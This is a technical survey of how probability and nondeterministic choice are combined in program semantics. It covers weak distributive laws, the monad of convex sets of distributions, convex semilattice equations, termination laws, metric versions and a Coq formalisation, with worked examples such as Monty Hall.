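Kleene algebra is the algebra of regular expressions, with operations for sequencing, choice and repetition, and one can use its equations to prove that two programs behave alike. Ong and Kozen study a probabilistic version with *angelic* nondeterminism, which the programmer controls, rather than *demonic* nondeterminism, which an adversary controls. Their automata run a population of agents. At a choice state, an agent copies itself and sends one copy to each successor. At a probabilistic state, each agent samples its next state independently of the others. An agent that halts successfully contributes the string of letters it has read, so the meaning of an automaton is a distribution over multisets of strings.

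Ong and Kozen prove that an algorithm can decide whether two such automata, or two expressions, have the same meaning. It works with polynomials whose variables are the automaton's states:

1. Write the two starting points as polynomials and subtract one from the other.
2. Set every variable to 1. If the result is not zero, the two assign different probabilities to some outcome, so they are not equivalent.
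3. For each letter, replace every state by the polynomial for its next move, and separate the result by how many agents have just accepted. Test each new polynomial as in step 2.
4. Check whether the new polynomials are sums of multiples of the ones already collected. If they all are, the starting points are equivalent. If not, add the new ones and return to step 3.

The procedure always stops because, by Hilbert's basis theorem, it can add new polynomials of this kind only finitely many times. It may be slow, and Ong and Kozen expect it to need at least exponential space in the worst case. They also leave open whether their equations are complete, meaning sufficient to prove every true equivalence.

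This notion of equivalence takes correlations into account. Suppose one program tosses a single coin and accepts both a and b on heads and neither on tails. Its polynomial is ½ab + ½. Another program tosses a separate coin for each string, so its polynomial is (½a + ½)(½b + ½) = ¼ab + ¼a + ¼b + ¼. The two programs are not equivalent under this notion because their polynomials differ, but the traditional test, which compares one string at a time, treats them as equivalent because both accept each string with probability ½.

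### When copies matter

Multisets suit questions about things that really do come in copies. Suppose a system sends a request to two servers, and each independently gives a correct answer (a) with probability 0.9 and fails (b) otherwise. Then

(0.9a + 0.1b)² = 0.81a² + 0.18ab + 0.01b²,

so at least one correct answer arrives with probability 0.99. A single server would give 0.9. Questions about how many packets arrive or how many backups survive have the same form.

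Now suppose the system contacts only one of the two servers, and nobody knows which. Both follow the same law, so the probability of a correct answer is 0.9. The multiset model samples both servers before the choice. An opponent who sees both answers can then pick a failure whenever there is one, which lowers the probability to 0.81. With n identical options it falls to 0.9ⁿ. This is still a valid lower bound, because the opponent can do everything that a less informed one can. But the bound gets looser each time the modeller lists the same option again, even though the system itself is unchanged.

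Selecting a result at random does not solve the problem. Jacobs proves that a random draw from the sampled multiset follows the average of the original distributions, weighted by their numbers of copies. For two copies of ω and one of ρ, the probability of a is 17/36. If the modeller knows only that the true law is ω or ρ, the right bounds on this probability are 1/3 and 3/4, and writing ω down twice is no evidence that it is twice as likely. In Liell-Cock and Staton's urn, even the number of balls is unknown, so a count of copies would not correspond to any known quantity.

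Indexed valuations describe an unknown law better, because the outer layer is still a set and listing a law twice has no effect. Their drawback is that ⟨½x, ½x⟩ and ⟨1x⟩ count as different even though both give x probability 1. The difference is useful when the entries are paths through a program and a later choice may depend on an earlier toss. But no observation could distinguish the two when the modeller knows a law of the world only through its outcomes.

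Neither composite is commutative, although sets and distributions each are. With multisets, making two copies and then tossing a coin gives each copy its own toss, (½a + ½b)², while tossing first gives both copies the same result, ½a² + ½b². With indexed valuations, the coin and urn example still depends on the order. Drawing from the urn before the toss gives two possible values, ⟨½r, ½r⟩ and ⟨½g, ½b⟩, while drawing after it gives those two plus ⟨½r, ½b⟩ and ⟨½g, ½r⟩.

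## Weak distributive laws and the monad of convex sets

Counting repetitions preserves Beck's distributive law but loses idempotence. The alternative is to keep both kinds of choice idempotent and weaken the law. Plotkin's argument uses naturality and the two unit axioms, so the weaker law must drop one of them. Without naturality, the answer would depend on how the modeller labels or merges outcomes. The unit axiom for the powerset monad is also hard to give up, because it only requires that chance alone remains when every set has a single member. The remaining option is to drop the unit axiom for distributions, which concerns a set that has probability 1.

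### Dropping one unit axiom

In 2009, Ross Street and Gabriella Böhm, motivated by quantum algebra, studied laws that keep Beck's two flattening axioms but weaken the unit axioms in various ways. Garner (2018), in *The Vietoris monad and weak distributive laws*, singled out the version now usually called a *weak distributive law*. It keeps naturality, both flattening axioms and the unit axiom of the outer monad, but drops the unit axiom of the inner one.

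In one of Garner's examples, both layers are sets. No distributive law swaps the layers, but a weak one does. It sends a finite family of sets to the collection of all finite sets that lie inside the family's union and share at least one member with each set in the family. For {{a, b}, {c, d}}, this collection contains nine sets, from {a, c} to {a, b, c, d}. The family {{x, y}} goes to the collection containing {x}, {y} and {x, y}, whereas the dropped axiom would allow only {x} and {y}.

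### Goy and Petrişan's law

Goy and Petrişan (2020), in *Combining probabilistic and non-deterministic choice via weak distributive laws*, found the corresponding law for chance and unknown choice. Let Σ pᵢAᵢ stand for the value that gives the set Aᵢ probability pᵢ. Their law is

Σ pᵢAᵢ ↦ { Σ pᵢφᵢ : φᵢ is a distribution on Aᵢ }.

The failed candidate selected one member of each set, while this law selects a distribution on each set. For Plotkin's test value, it gives

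½{a, b} + ½{c, d} ↦ { ½(s·a + (1 − s)·b) + ½(t·c + (1 − t)·d) : 0 ≤ s, t ≤ 1 }.

This is a filled square, and its corners are the four distributions that the candidate produced. We can now repeat Plotkin's mergers:

- Merge a with b as x, and c with d as y. Every point of the square becomes ½x + ½y, as the unit axiom for sets requires.
- Merge a with c as x, and b with d as y. The probability of x becomes (s + t)/2, which takes every value from 0 to 1. If we merge before applying the law, we get {x, y} with probability 1, and the law sends this to all distributions on x and y. The two results agree.
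- Merge a with d as x, and b with c as y. The probability of x is now (s + 1 − t)/2, which again takes every value from 0 to 1, so the results agree here too.

The distribution ½x + ½y, which was missing from the candidate when we merged too early, is now present in both orders. Goy, Petrişan and Aiguier remark that, unsurprisingly, the weak law drops the axiom the argument relied on.

The law sends the set {a, b}, taken with probability 1, to the convex set of all distributions s·a + (1 − s)·b, whereas the axiom would give only the two endpoints. The extra distributions are those that a scheduler can reach by choosing between a and b at random. They don't affect bounds on expected values, but they can affect other quantities. For example, if a scores 0 and b scores 1, the variance of the score is s(1 − s), which is 0 at both endpoints and ¼ at s = ½. A modeller who wants to bound a variance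 therefore has to decide whether the unknown mechanism could be random.

The law turns finite sets into infinite ones, so the powerset has to include infinite sets from here on. Goy and Petrişan's version also includes the empty set. No distribution exists on the empty set, so if an empty set has positive probability, the whole result is empty.

### Where the formula comes from

Goy and Petrişan derived this formula using a standard recipe from Garner. A step that returns a set of possible results is equivalent to a relation, which pairs each input with each of its possible results. Garner showed that a weak distributive law between a monad and the powerset monad amounts to a way of extending the first monad from functions to relations, and his recipe gives that extension.

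For distributions, the recipe uses *couplings*. Let R be a relation between X and Y. A distribution μ on X and a distribution ν on Y count as related if there is a joint distribution on the pairs in R whose totals are μ and ν. To obtain the law, let R pair each set A with each of its members. A coupling is then a joint distribution over pairs (A, x) with x in A. Once we know A, the member x has some distribution φ_A on A. If Φ is the distribution over sets, then

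ν = Σ Φ(A)·φ_A,

which is Goy and Petrişan's formula.

Couplings also have to work over several steps. Suppose ρ couples μ with ν, and σ couples ν with a third distribution ω. The formula

τ(x, y, z) = ρ(x, y)·σ(y, z)/ν(y)

joins them into one distribution over triples, and ignoring y gives a coupling of μ with ω.

Petrişan's talk slides, *Compositionality of Effects in Semantics and Automata Theory*, list what else the recipe needs and where it falls short. Flattening passes the test. Suppose that merging outcomes turns μ into ν, and that ν is the average of several distributions. We can then split μ into distributions that merge into the given ones, by dividing the probability of each merged outcome among the original outcomes in the proportions they have in μ. The unit would pass the corresponding test if every distribution that becomes certain after a merger had been certain before. It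 fails, since ½x + ½y becomes certain when x and y merge. The recipe therefore gives every axiom except the unit axiom for D.

### Keeping only the convex sets

A weak law does not turn arbitrary sets of distributions into a monad. In a monad, treating a value as a certain result and then flattening must return the same value. If a set K of distributions is given probability 1, the law produces every distribution over the members of K, and flattening turns each of these into a weighted average of those members. The result is the set of all such averages, called the *convex hull* of K. For K = {r, ½g + ½b}, the hull is the segment from the coin example with one shared choice.

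Taking the hull a second time changes nothing. Mathematicians call any such operation idempotent, and they *split* it by factoring it into two maps:

1. One map takes each set of distributions to its convex hull.
2. The other regards each convex set as an ordinary set of distributions.

If we apply the second map to a convex set and then apply the first, we get the same set back. Garner proved that whenever such a splitting exists, the intermediate construction is a monad. We flatten by treating the convex sets as ordinary sets, applying Beck's flattening with the weak law, and then taking the hull. For distributions, this gives the monad of convex sets.

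The same procedure explains Garner's other examples. For sets of sets, the operation adds all non-empty unions, so the monad consists of families closed under such unions. In *Convexity via Weak Distributive Laws*, Bonchi and Santamaria (2022) replace probabilities with weights from more general number systems. For a class of these systems, they also obtain a convex closure and a monad of convex subsets.

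Petrişan and Sarkis (2021), in *Semialgebras and Weak Distributive Laws*, explain the missing axiom differently, by enlarging a monad with a new unit. In the enlarged version of D, a value is either a plain outcome x or a distribution, and x differs from the distribution 1·x. They prove that weak laws for the original monad correspond to full distributive laws for the enlarged one that meet an extra condition. Under the full law corresponding to Goy and Petrişan's, the plain set {a, b} goes to the plain outcomes a and b, while the set {a, b} with probability 1 goes to all distributions on {a, b}. Plotkin's argument does not apply to the enlarged monad, because x +ₚ x is now 1·x rather than x. Splitting the idempotent then removes the distinction between x and 1·x, so chance is idempotent again in the monad of convex sets.

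### Composing steps with convex sets

C(X) denotes the set of convex sets of distributions on X. The unit takes x to the set whose only member is the distribution that gives x probability 1. Flattening starts from a convex set whose members are distributions over convex sets. For each member Σ pᵢKᵢ, it forms every average Σ pᵢμᵢ with μᵢ in Kᵢ, and collects the results into one set. This set is already convex, so there is no need to take its convex hull.

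Now let K be a convex set of distributions on X, and let f be a step that takes each x to a convex set f(x) of distributions on Y. Kleisli composition gives

f*(K) = { Σ μ(x)·ν_x : μ ∈ K, and ν_x ∈ f(x) for each x }.

This is the rule from *A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism*, with an unknown μ instead of a fixed one. nLab's *convex powerset of distributions monad* gives the composition for convex sets with finitely many corners. Combining corners is then enough, since each corner of f*(K) comes from one corner of K and one corner of each f(x).

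For example, suppose a machine is worn with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4. A sound machine keeps running. A worn one keeps running with probability ½ and otherwise either stops safely or crashes, and nobody knows how likely each is. Then

- K = { (1 − w)·sound + w·worn : 0.2 ≤ w ≤ 0.4 }
- f(sound) = { run }
- f(worn) = { ½·run + ½(u·stop + (1 − u)·crash) : 0 ≤ u ≤ 1 }

K has two corners, f(sound) has one and f(worn) has two, which makes four combinations:

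| Probability of wear | If a worn machine fails | Resulting distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | it stops | 0.9·run + 0.1·stop |
| 0.2 | it crashes | 0.9·run + 0.1·crash |
| 0.4 | it stops | 0.8·run + 0.2·stop |
| 0.4 | it crashes | 0.8·run + 0.2·crash |

The composite is the filled quadrilateral with these corners. The machine crashes with probability between 0 and 0.2 and keeps running with probability between 0.8 and 0.9.

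In C, the result of Varacca and Winskel's commands *toss*, *reset* and *choose* no longer depends on how they are grouped. With ordinary sets of distributions, one grouping gave three possible distributions and the other gave two. In C, *choose* returns the set L of all distributions on 0 and 1. Combining *reset* with *choose* first gives L from either state, and putting *toss* in front gives ½L + ½L. This equals L because the average of two distributions on 0 and 1 is another such distribution. Combining *toss* with *reset* first makes the state certainly 0, and *choose* then gives L as well.

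The equation ½K + ½K = K, which failed for the two-element set {x, y}, holds for every convex set K. Convex sets avoid the inconsistency by including the intermediate distributions, whereas indexed valuations avoid it by keeping the two copies distinct.

### Why no other law is possible

Researchers had used convex sets of distributions long before 2020, but had defined the monad by hand. Petrişan recalls that these constructions remained somewhat mysterious, and asks whether they were canonical in any sense. The uniqueness result of Goncharov and colleagues is a strong answer because it covers distributions as a special case of a general theorem.

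The theorem concerns *accessible* constructions F, meaning that every value in F(X) involves fewer elements of X than some fixed bound, which may be infinite. For any such F, a natural law from F(P(X)) to P(F(X)) that satisfies the two powerset axioms exists if and only if F *preserves weak pullbacks*. The law is then unique, and Garner's recipe gives it.

Finite distributions are accessible because each involves finitely many outcomes. To check the other condition, take a distribution β on B and a distribution γ on C. Suppose that a function f on B and a function g on C turn them into the same distribution δ. Preserving weak pullbacks means that β and γ must then be the totals of some joint distribution on the pairs (b, c) with f(b) = g(c). One such joint distribution is

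β(b)·γ(c)/δ(f(b)),

taken over the pairs where β(b) and γ(c) are positive. Adding up over c gives β, adding up over b gives γ, and only finitely many pairs are involved. Both conditions hold, so Goy and Petrişan's law is the only possible one.

Formal sums with integer coefficients fail the test because negative coefficients allow cancellation. If a map sends x and y to the same element, it sends x − y to 0. The empty sum on the empty set also maps to 0, but the empty set has no elements to pair with x or y, so no sum over pairs projects to both x − y and the empty sum. By the theorem, no law of this kind turns a formal sum of sets into a set of formal sums.

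The main difficulty in proving uniqueness is to show that every law is *monotone*, which means that adding options to the sets never removes a possible result. Mathematicians already knew that a monotone law had to be the one from Garner's recipe. For distributions, the new argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Start from Σ pᵢxᵢ and replace each outcome xᵢ by an infinite set of copies of it.
2. The law must return at least one distribution over the copies, because merging all copies of each outcome has to give back Σ pᵢxᵢ.
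3. That distribution uses finitely many copies, so it leaves out some copy of every outcome. Label the copies it uses "left" and all others "right".
4. By naturality, when each outcome has one left and one right version, the law must allow the distribution that uses only left versions. Goncharov and colleagues show that this is enough to make the law monotone.

The third step fails for the full powerset, since a set may contain every copy. This explains why the full powerset has three laws of this type. For {{0, 1}, {2}}, the law from Garner's recipe gives {0, 2}, {1, 2} and {0, 1, 2}, while the other two each give only {0, 1, 2}. Finite sets, like finite distributions, leave copies out, and the finite powerset has a single law.

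A safety analyst would also want monotonicity. If the analyst discovers another possible outcome of an unknown choice and adds it to the model, the set of possible distributions may grow but never loses a member. The addition can therefore worsen a worst-case bound but cannot improve it.

### Continuous outcomes

When a sensor error may take any value in an interval, mathematicians use probability measures on a topological space, because finite distributions do not cover this case. The weak distributive law must then also be continuous, so that a small change in the input produces only a small change in the result.

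*Monotone weak distributive laws over the lifted powerset monad* settles the question for compact Hausdorff spaces, which include closed intervals. Probability measures on such a space form the *Radon monad*, and its closed subsets form the *Vietoris monad*. Alexandre Goy had conjectured that a weak law combines the two. The paper proves that exactly one monotone weak law exists if we exclude the empty set, and none if we include it.

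A small example shows the problem with the empty set. Let {x} have probability p and the empty set probability 1 − p. For every p below 1, the result is empty, because a branch with positive probability has no options. At p = 1, the result is {x}. The empty set is isolated from all other sets in the topology of the Vietoris monad, so this change is discontinuous and no continuous law can produce it. Credal sets are non-empty by definition, so excluding the empty set does not rule out any of them.

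Goubault-Larrecq (2024), in *Weak Distributive Laws between Monads of Continuous Valuations and of Non-Deterministic Choice*, had constructed the same law shortly before, as a special case of a much broader result. Goubault-Larrecq models chance by *continuous valuations*, which assign weights to open sets and closely resemble measures. The total weight may be exactly 1, at most 1 or unrestricted. Weak laws exist for three kinds of unknown choice, but some need better-behaved spaces than others:

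| Kind of choice | Spaces on which the law exists | Resulting monad |
|---|---|---|
| Demonic | all topological spaces | superlinear previsions |
| Angelic | certain classes, such as locally compact spaces | sublinear previsions |
| Erratic (tracks both bounds) | typically stably compact spaces, which include all compact Hausdorff ones | forks |

*Previsions* describe a set of distributions by bounds on expected values, and a *fork* is a pair of such bounds. Goubault-Larrecq had introduced all three monads in earlier work, without using weak distributive laws. The general method leads back to these monads, which is further evidence that it captures the right notion of combination. The demonic case has the fewest restrictions, which is useful for safety because this case gives the worst-case bounds.

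### Where the method stops working

On plain sets, monotone weak laws over the powerset exist for lists, multisets, distributions and finite sets. Adding another layer on top of an existing combination is much harder. *Monotone weak distributive laws over the lifted powerset monad* proves that no monotone weak law swaps the convex-set construction with itself. Such a law might have provided two layers of sets over distributions, which could represent the choices of two parties, such as a designer and an opponent.

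The proof depends on a condition about mergers. If a merged value is an average of several parts, the original value must be an average of parts that merge into them. Single distributions meet this condition, but convex sets of distributions do not. The paper takes its counterexample from Harald Woracek and Ana Sokolova. For a concrete instance, let K be the segment from ¾b + ¼c to ½a + ½c. Merging a into b turns K into the segment from ¾b + ¼c to ½b + ½c, which is the average ½{b} + ½N, where N is the segment from ½b + ½c to c.

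Suppose K were a matching average ½M′ + ½N′, where M′ merges into {b} and N′ merges into N. The endpoint ¾b + ¼c assigns probability 0 to a, so M′ must contain b. The endpoint ½a + ½c assigns probability ½ to c, so M′ must contain a and N′ must contain c. The average must then also contain ½b + ½c, which is not in K.

The same condition fails for every combination the paper tests on monoids, which are sets with an associative multiplication and a unit. These results leave open whether non-monotone laws exist. Such a law would be a poor basis for worst-case bounds, because adding an option to a model could remove a possible outcome.

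## Convex semilattices: the equations of mixed choice

The powerset monad and the distribution monad each have a short list of equations that determines when two expressions mean the same thing. The list for the monad of convex sets consists of both these lists and one more law that connects them.

### One law between chance and unknown choice

A *convex semilattice* is a set with an operation ⊕ and an operation +ₚ for each p strictly between 0 and 1. They satisfy these laws:

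- ⊕ is associative, commutative and idempotent.
- +ₚ obeys the laws of a convex algebra, including x +ₚ x = x.
- (x ⊕ y) +ₚ z = (x +ₚ z) ⊕ (y +ₚ z).

The last law, distributivity, compares two orders of events. On the left, someone tosses a coin first, and the unknown choice between x and y happens only if the toss selects the branch containing it. On the right, the unknown choice comes first, and the toss then determines whether it matters. The two sides are equal because the choice affects only one branch, so a chooser gains nothing by seeing the result of the toss first.

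If both branches contain a choice, the chooser needs a plan for each. In the coin example, using the law on both sides of +_½ gives

(r ⊕ g) +_½ (r ⊕ b) = r ⊕ (r +_½ b) ⊕ (g +_½ r) ⊕ (g +_½ b).

The right-hand side lists four complete plans, one for each corner of the quadrilateral. Choosing a plan before the toss is equivalent to choosing a colour after it, as long as a plan may give different answers for heads and tails. With one shared choice, the expression is r ⊕ (g +_½ b), which denotes the segment, and the laws do not make the two expressions equal. The laws also omit the opposite distributive equation, in which ⊕ distributes over +ₚ, because it would make all probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 indistinguishable.

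### Why the sets have to be convex

Convexity appears nowhere in this list, but the laws imply it. Bonchi, Sokolova and Vignudelli (2020), in *Presenting convex sets of probability distributions by convex semilattices and unique bases*, derive the *convexity law*,

x ⊕ y = x ⊕ y ⊕ (x +ₚ y).

The derivation starts from x ⊕ y and rewrites it four times:

| Expression | Reason |
|---|---|
| (x ⊕ y) +ₚ (x ⊕ y) | +ₚ is idempotent |
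| (x +ₚ (x ⊕ y)) ⊕ (y +ₚ (x ⊕ y)) | distributive law |
| (x +ₚ x) ⊕ (x +ₚ y) ⊕ (y +ₚ x) ⊕ (y +ₚ y) | distributive law on the other side |
| x ⊕ (x +ₚ y) ⊕ (y +ₚ x) ⊕ y | +ₚ is idempotent |

The last line already contains x +ₚ y. Since ⊕ is idempotent, adding another copy changes nothing, so x ⊕ y ⊕ (x +ₚ y) equals x ⊕ y.

The first line introduces a coin toss whose two sides lead to the same unknown choice. The chooser can still answer x on heads and y on tails, which produces the mixture. Mio and Vignudelli (2020), in *Monads and Quantitative Equational Theories for Nondeterminism and Probability*, credit Roberto Segala with observing that convexity corresponds to schedulers that may choose at random. A modeller who wants to exclude such schedulers must drop one of the laws. In indexed valuations, x +ₚ x = x does not hold, so the derivation fails at its first step.

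### Unique bases and normal forms

To connect the expressions with sets, let C(X) now contain only the *finitely generated* convex sets, those that are the convex hull of finitely many distributions. A polygon is finitely generated, while a disc is not, because it has infinitely many extreme points. Each expression then stands for a set:

- An outcome x stands for the set whose only member gives x probability 1.
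- S ⊕ T is the convex hull of the union of S and T.
- S +ₚ T contains every average pμ + (1 − p)ν with μ in S and ν in T.

The laws present the monad C in the same sense as the laws of ⊕ present the powerset monad. Expressions that are provably equal stand for the same set, because convex sets satisfy the laws. It is harder to show that the laws suffice to prove every true equation. Bonchi, Sokolova and Vignudelli showed this in 2019, and their later paper gives another proof that uses corners.

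A *base* of a convex set is a finite set of distributions whose convex hull is the whole set, and none of which is a weighted average of the others. Bonchi and colleagues prove that every finitely generated convex set has exactly one base. Suppose that D and E are both bases of the same set, and let d be a member of D. Then d is an average of members of E, and each of those is an average of members of D. Substitution gives d as an average of members of D. If d had a weight below 1 in this average, we could remove it and rescale the remaining weights to make d an average of the other members, contradicting the definition of a base. So d has weight 1, which means that every member of E with positive weight in the first average is d itself. So d belongs to E, and the same argument with D and E exchanged shows that the two bases are equal.

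This gives every expression a normal form, which we can reach in three steps:

1. Use the distributive law to expand the expression into t₁ ⊕ … ⊕ tₙ, where each tᵢ contains only probabilistic choices. Bonchi and colleagues show that the rewriting always ends.
2. Simplify each tᵢ to a distribution, using the laws of +ₚ.
3. Delete every tᵢ that repeats another or is an average of the others. The convexity law covers averages of two terms. For three terms, one can add a mixture of the first two, mix that with the third, and then delete the intermediate mixture.

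The distributions that remain form the base. Two expressions for the same set have the same base, so they reduce to the same normal form. Reducing the first expression to that form and then reversing the second's reduction proves them equal. The expansion can be large, since a random choice among ten branches with two options each produces 1,024 plans.

For example, suppose two engineers describe a component that either runs (x) or crashes (y). One writes that it runs with probability ½ and that otherwise nobody knows what it does:

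x +_½ (x ⊕ y) = (x +_½ x) ⊕ (x +_½ y) = x ⊕ (x +_½ y).

The other writes that an unknown factor is at work. Either the component crashes half the time, or it runs with probability ⅔ and otherwise nobody knows:

(x +_½ y) ⊕ (x +_⅔ (x ⊕ y)) = (x +_½ y) ⊕ x ⊕ (x +_⅔ y).

The three terms stand for ½x + ½y, x and ⅔x + ⅓y. The last is an average of the others,

⅔x + ⅓y = ⅓·x + ⅔·(½x + ½y),

so we can delete it. Both descriptions have the base {x, ½x + ½y}, so they are equal, and in both the probability of a crash lies between 0 and ½. If the first engineer had written ⅓ instead of ½, the base would have been {x, ⅓x + ⅔y} and the descriptions would have differed.

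A program that stores only the corners has to recompute them whenever a modeller merges outcomes. Bonchi and colleagues give the example of the base {½x + ½y, ½x + ½z, z}. If we merge x and y as a and rename z as b, these distributions become a, ½a + ½b and b. The middle one is no longer a corner, although the three still generate the right set.

### Programs that stop or fail

A program may also stop without producing a result. The symbol ★ stands for this case. Mio, Sarkis and Vignudelli (2020), in *Combining Nondeterminism, Probability, and Termination*, find the monad that corresponds to each of three sets of laws for ★.

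The *pointed* theory has no equations for ★, so ★ behaves like one more outcome. A value is a convex set of distributions on X ∪ {★}.

Adding the equation x ⊕ ★ = x makes failure, ★, neutral in an unknown choice, which means every value already includes the option of failing. So if a set contains a distribution, it also contains every distribution we can get by moving probability from ordinary outcomes to ★.

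Adding the *black-hole law* x +ₚ ★ = ★ as well makes failure absorbing in a random choice, however small its probability. A value is then either a convex set of distributions on ordinary outcomes or ★ alone, which takes the place of the empty set. Converting a set from the pointed theory means discarding every distribution that gives ★ positive probability, and if none is left the result is ★. The motivation for this law comes from models in which a program first resolves the unknown choices in both branches and then combines the results at random, so if one branch has no options, it gives no result to combine with the other's. Goy and Petrişan's law treats the empty set in the same way.

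The differences matter for safety. Take (crash +_½ ★) ⊕ run, a system that may simply run, or may instead crash or stop with equal probability:

| Laws for ★ | Highest probability of a crash | Highest probability of ★ |
|---|---|---|
| none | ½ | ½ |
| x ⊕ ★ = x | ½ | 1 |
| x ⊕ ★ = x and x +ₚ ★ = ★ | 0 | 0 |

With both laws, crash +_½ ★ reduces to ★, and ★ ⊕ run reduces to run, so the possible crash disappears from the model. The neutral law alone is safe for an upper bound on the probability of a crash, because moving probability to ★ can't raise the probability of an ordinary outcome. But it makes any upper bound on the probability of ★ useless. If stopping is itself the harm, the pointed theory is the right choice among the three.

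Failure can also be absorbing in an unknown choice, with x ⊕ ★ = ★, so a program that may fail counts as one that fails. Mio and colleagues mostly leave this law to future work, but report that it seems to give a monad when combined with the black-hole law.

Sokolova and Woracek (2017), in *Termination in Convex Sets of Distributions*, find many ways to add a single new value ★ to a convex algebra. The new value may be a black hole, which absorbs every value it is combined with, or it may imitate an existing value w, so that x +ₚ ★ equals x +ₚ w for every old x. In a mixed case, w is an extreme point, and ★ absorbs w but imitates it when combined with any other value. They describe all the possibilities for distributions and for convex sets of distributions.

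However, only the black hole works uniformly for all convex algebras and all the maps between them. Imitation fails because we would have to select a w in every algebra so that every map takes the selected value in one algebra to the selected value in the other. An algebra with a single value can map to any value of a larger one, so every value of the larger one would have to be the selected w, which is impossible. The pointed theory avoids this restriction by adding mixtures such as x +_½ ★ as new values, along with ★ itself.

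### Distances between models

Probabilities in a model are usually estimates, but under these laws any difference between two models, however small, makes them unequal. Mio and Vignudelli therefore replace equality with a distance. Suppose any two outcomes have a distance between 0 and 1. The *Kantorovich distance* between two distributions is the smallest average distance between paired outcomes, over all ways of coupling the distributions. If any two different outcomes are at distance 1, this is the amount of probability one has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

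The *Hausdorff distance* extends this to sets. Each distribution in K has a distance to the nearest one in L, and each distribution in L has a distance to the nearest one in K. The distance between K and L is the largest of all these distances.

The equations carry over. Mio and Vignudelli write x =_ε y when x and y are at most ε apart, keep all the laws of convex semilattices with ε = 0, and add two rules. If x =_ε x′ and y =_δ y′, then

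- x ⊕ y and x′ ⊕ y′ are at most max(ε, δ) apart;
- x +ₚ y and x′ +ₚ y′ are at most pε + (1 − p)δ apart.

They prove that this system presents the monad of convex sets with the Hausdorff–Kantorovich distance.

We can use the rules to find the distance between the segment and the quadrilateral, with all colours at distance 1 from each other:

1. Since g = g +_½ g, and g and b are at distance 1, the second rule puts g and g +_½ b at most ½ apart.
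2. Let m be r +_½ (g +_½ b), the midpoint of the segment. By the second rule again, r +_½ g and m are at most ¼ apart. The same holds for r +_½ b and m.
3. By the convexity law, the segment r ⊕ (g +_½ b) equals r ⊕ m ⊕ m ⊕ (g +_½ b).
4. Compare this term by term with the quadrilateral, r ⊕ (r +_½ g) ⊕ (r +_½ b) ⊕ (g +_½ b). The distances are at most 0, ¼, ¼ and 0, so the first rule puts the two sets at most ¼ apart.

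The two sets are no closer than ¼, because every distribution on the segment gives blue at least ¼ or green at most ¼, whereas the corner ½r + ½g gives blue 0 and green ½. The distance is therefore exactly ¼. In the scoring example, where scores range from −10 to 10, moving ¼ of the probability can change an expected score by at most ¼ × 20 = 5, which is exactly how far the bounds for the two sets differ. If green and blue were similar shades at distance 0.2, the distance between the sets would drop to 0.05.

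Mio and Vignudelli also prove that flattening never increases a distance. So an error of ε in the first step of a model leads to an error of at most ε in the result, as long as the second step doesn't magnify differences between its inputs.

The black-hole law is incompatible with these distances. The second rule puts x +ₚ ★ within 1 − p of x. The black-hole law makes x +ₚ ★ equal to ★, so ★ is within 1 − p of x for every p below 1. The distance between ★ and x must then be 0, and since this holds for every x, all values are equal. Mio and colleagues show that the neutral law does not cause this problem and has a metric version.

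### A machine-checked model

Plausible laws for mixed choice can have consequences a modeller doesn't want. In 2011, Jeremy Gibbons and Ralf Hinze proposed laws for reasoning about programs with both kinds of choice. One of them allowed a coin toss to move ahead of an earlier step, which, combined with the distributive law, made different probabilities indistinguishable. Gibbons and co-workers pointed out the mistake in 2016, although none of the earlier proofs had relied on it.

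*A Trustful Monad for Axiomatic Reasoning with Probability and Nondeterminism* (Affeldt, Garrigue and colleagues, 2020) removes the faulty law and builds a model of the remaining ones in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The Coq proofs show that non-empty convex sets of distributions form a monad and satisfy the laws. They also show that "true with probability p, otherwise false" and "true with probability q, otherwise false" are different in this model whenever p and q differ, so the laws cannot be used to prove them equal.

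The construction follows a thesis by Kwok-Ho Cheung. Formalising it revealed that one of Cheung's proofs used an operation for infinitely many options without defining it. Affeldt and colleagues made this operation basic and allowed all non-empty convex sets, because their first attempt with finitely generated sets led to complicated formal proofs. Their development therefore doesn't cover the normal forms of Bonchi and colleagues. An earlier Coq development had formalised indexed valuations, but theirs was the first to combine the two kinds of choice in a monad and keep x +ₚ x = x. Their development completed Monae, a Coq library for proving equations between programs. *A Practical Formalization of Monadic Equational Reasoning in Dependent-type Theory* (2023) describes a later version of the library that still includes these laws.

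Affeldt and colleagues tested the laws on the Monty Hall problem. A host hides a car behind one of three doors, and nobody knows how the host chooses. The player picks a door uniformly at random. The host then opens a different door without the car, again by an unknown choice if there are two such doors. The player may switch to the remaining door. Wherever the car is, the player's first pick misses it with probability ⅔, and switching then wins. Each of the three hiding places leads to the same biased coin c, so the host's choice among them gives c ⊕ c ⊕ c = c. They verified in Coq that the probability of winning is exactly ⅔ for switching and ⅓ for staying, despite the unknown choices.

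This result depends on the host hiding the car before the player picks. In a smaller example, a program tosses a coin, makes an unknown guess and reports whether the guess was right. Affeldt and colleagues prove that, whatever the coin's bias, this program equals a completely unknown choice between true and false, since the guess may depend on the toss. Similarly, a host who hid the car after seeing the player's pick could make switching always win or always lose.

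## Upper expectations as another description of convex sets

An engineer with a convex set of distributions usually wants bounds from it, such as the highest probability of a crash or the lowest expected profit. With finitely many outcomes, one can recover the set exactly from the bounds, as long as they cover every numerical score and not only every event. Bounds are also much easier to compose than sets.

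### The duality theorem

Let X be a finite set of outcomes, and let a score f give each outcome a real number. The *upper expectation* of f over a credal set K is

E(f) = max { Σ p(x)·f(x) : p ∈ K }.

The lower expectation of a score f is −E(−f), so the upper expectations of all scores also determine the lower ones. An event's upper probability is the upper expectation of the score that is 1 on the event's outcomes and 0 elsewhere.

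Every upper expectation has four properties:

- If f(x) ≤ g(x) for every x, then E(f) ≤ E(g) (monotone).
- E(f + g) ≤ E(f) + E(g) (subadditive).
- E(cf) = c·E(f) for every c ≥ 0 (positively homogeneous).
- E(f + c) = E(f) + c for every number c (additive for constants).

For a single distribution, the second property holds with equality. In a larger set, the inequality can be strict, because one distribution may maximize the expectation of f and another that of g, while the upper expectation of f + g uses the same distribution for both. In Ellsberg's urn, green and blue each have upper probability 2/3, but "green or blue" also has upper probability 2/3, which is less than their sum of 4/3.

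Halpern and Pucella, in *Characterizing and Reasoning about Probabilistic and Non-Probabilistic Expectation*, state the converse, which they credit to the statistician Peter Huber. Suppose that E is any rule that assigns a number to each score and has these four properties. Then E is the upper expectation of exactly one credal set, namely

K_E = { p : Σ p(x)·f(x) ≤ E(f) for every score f }.

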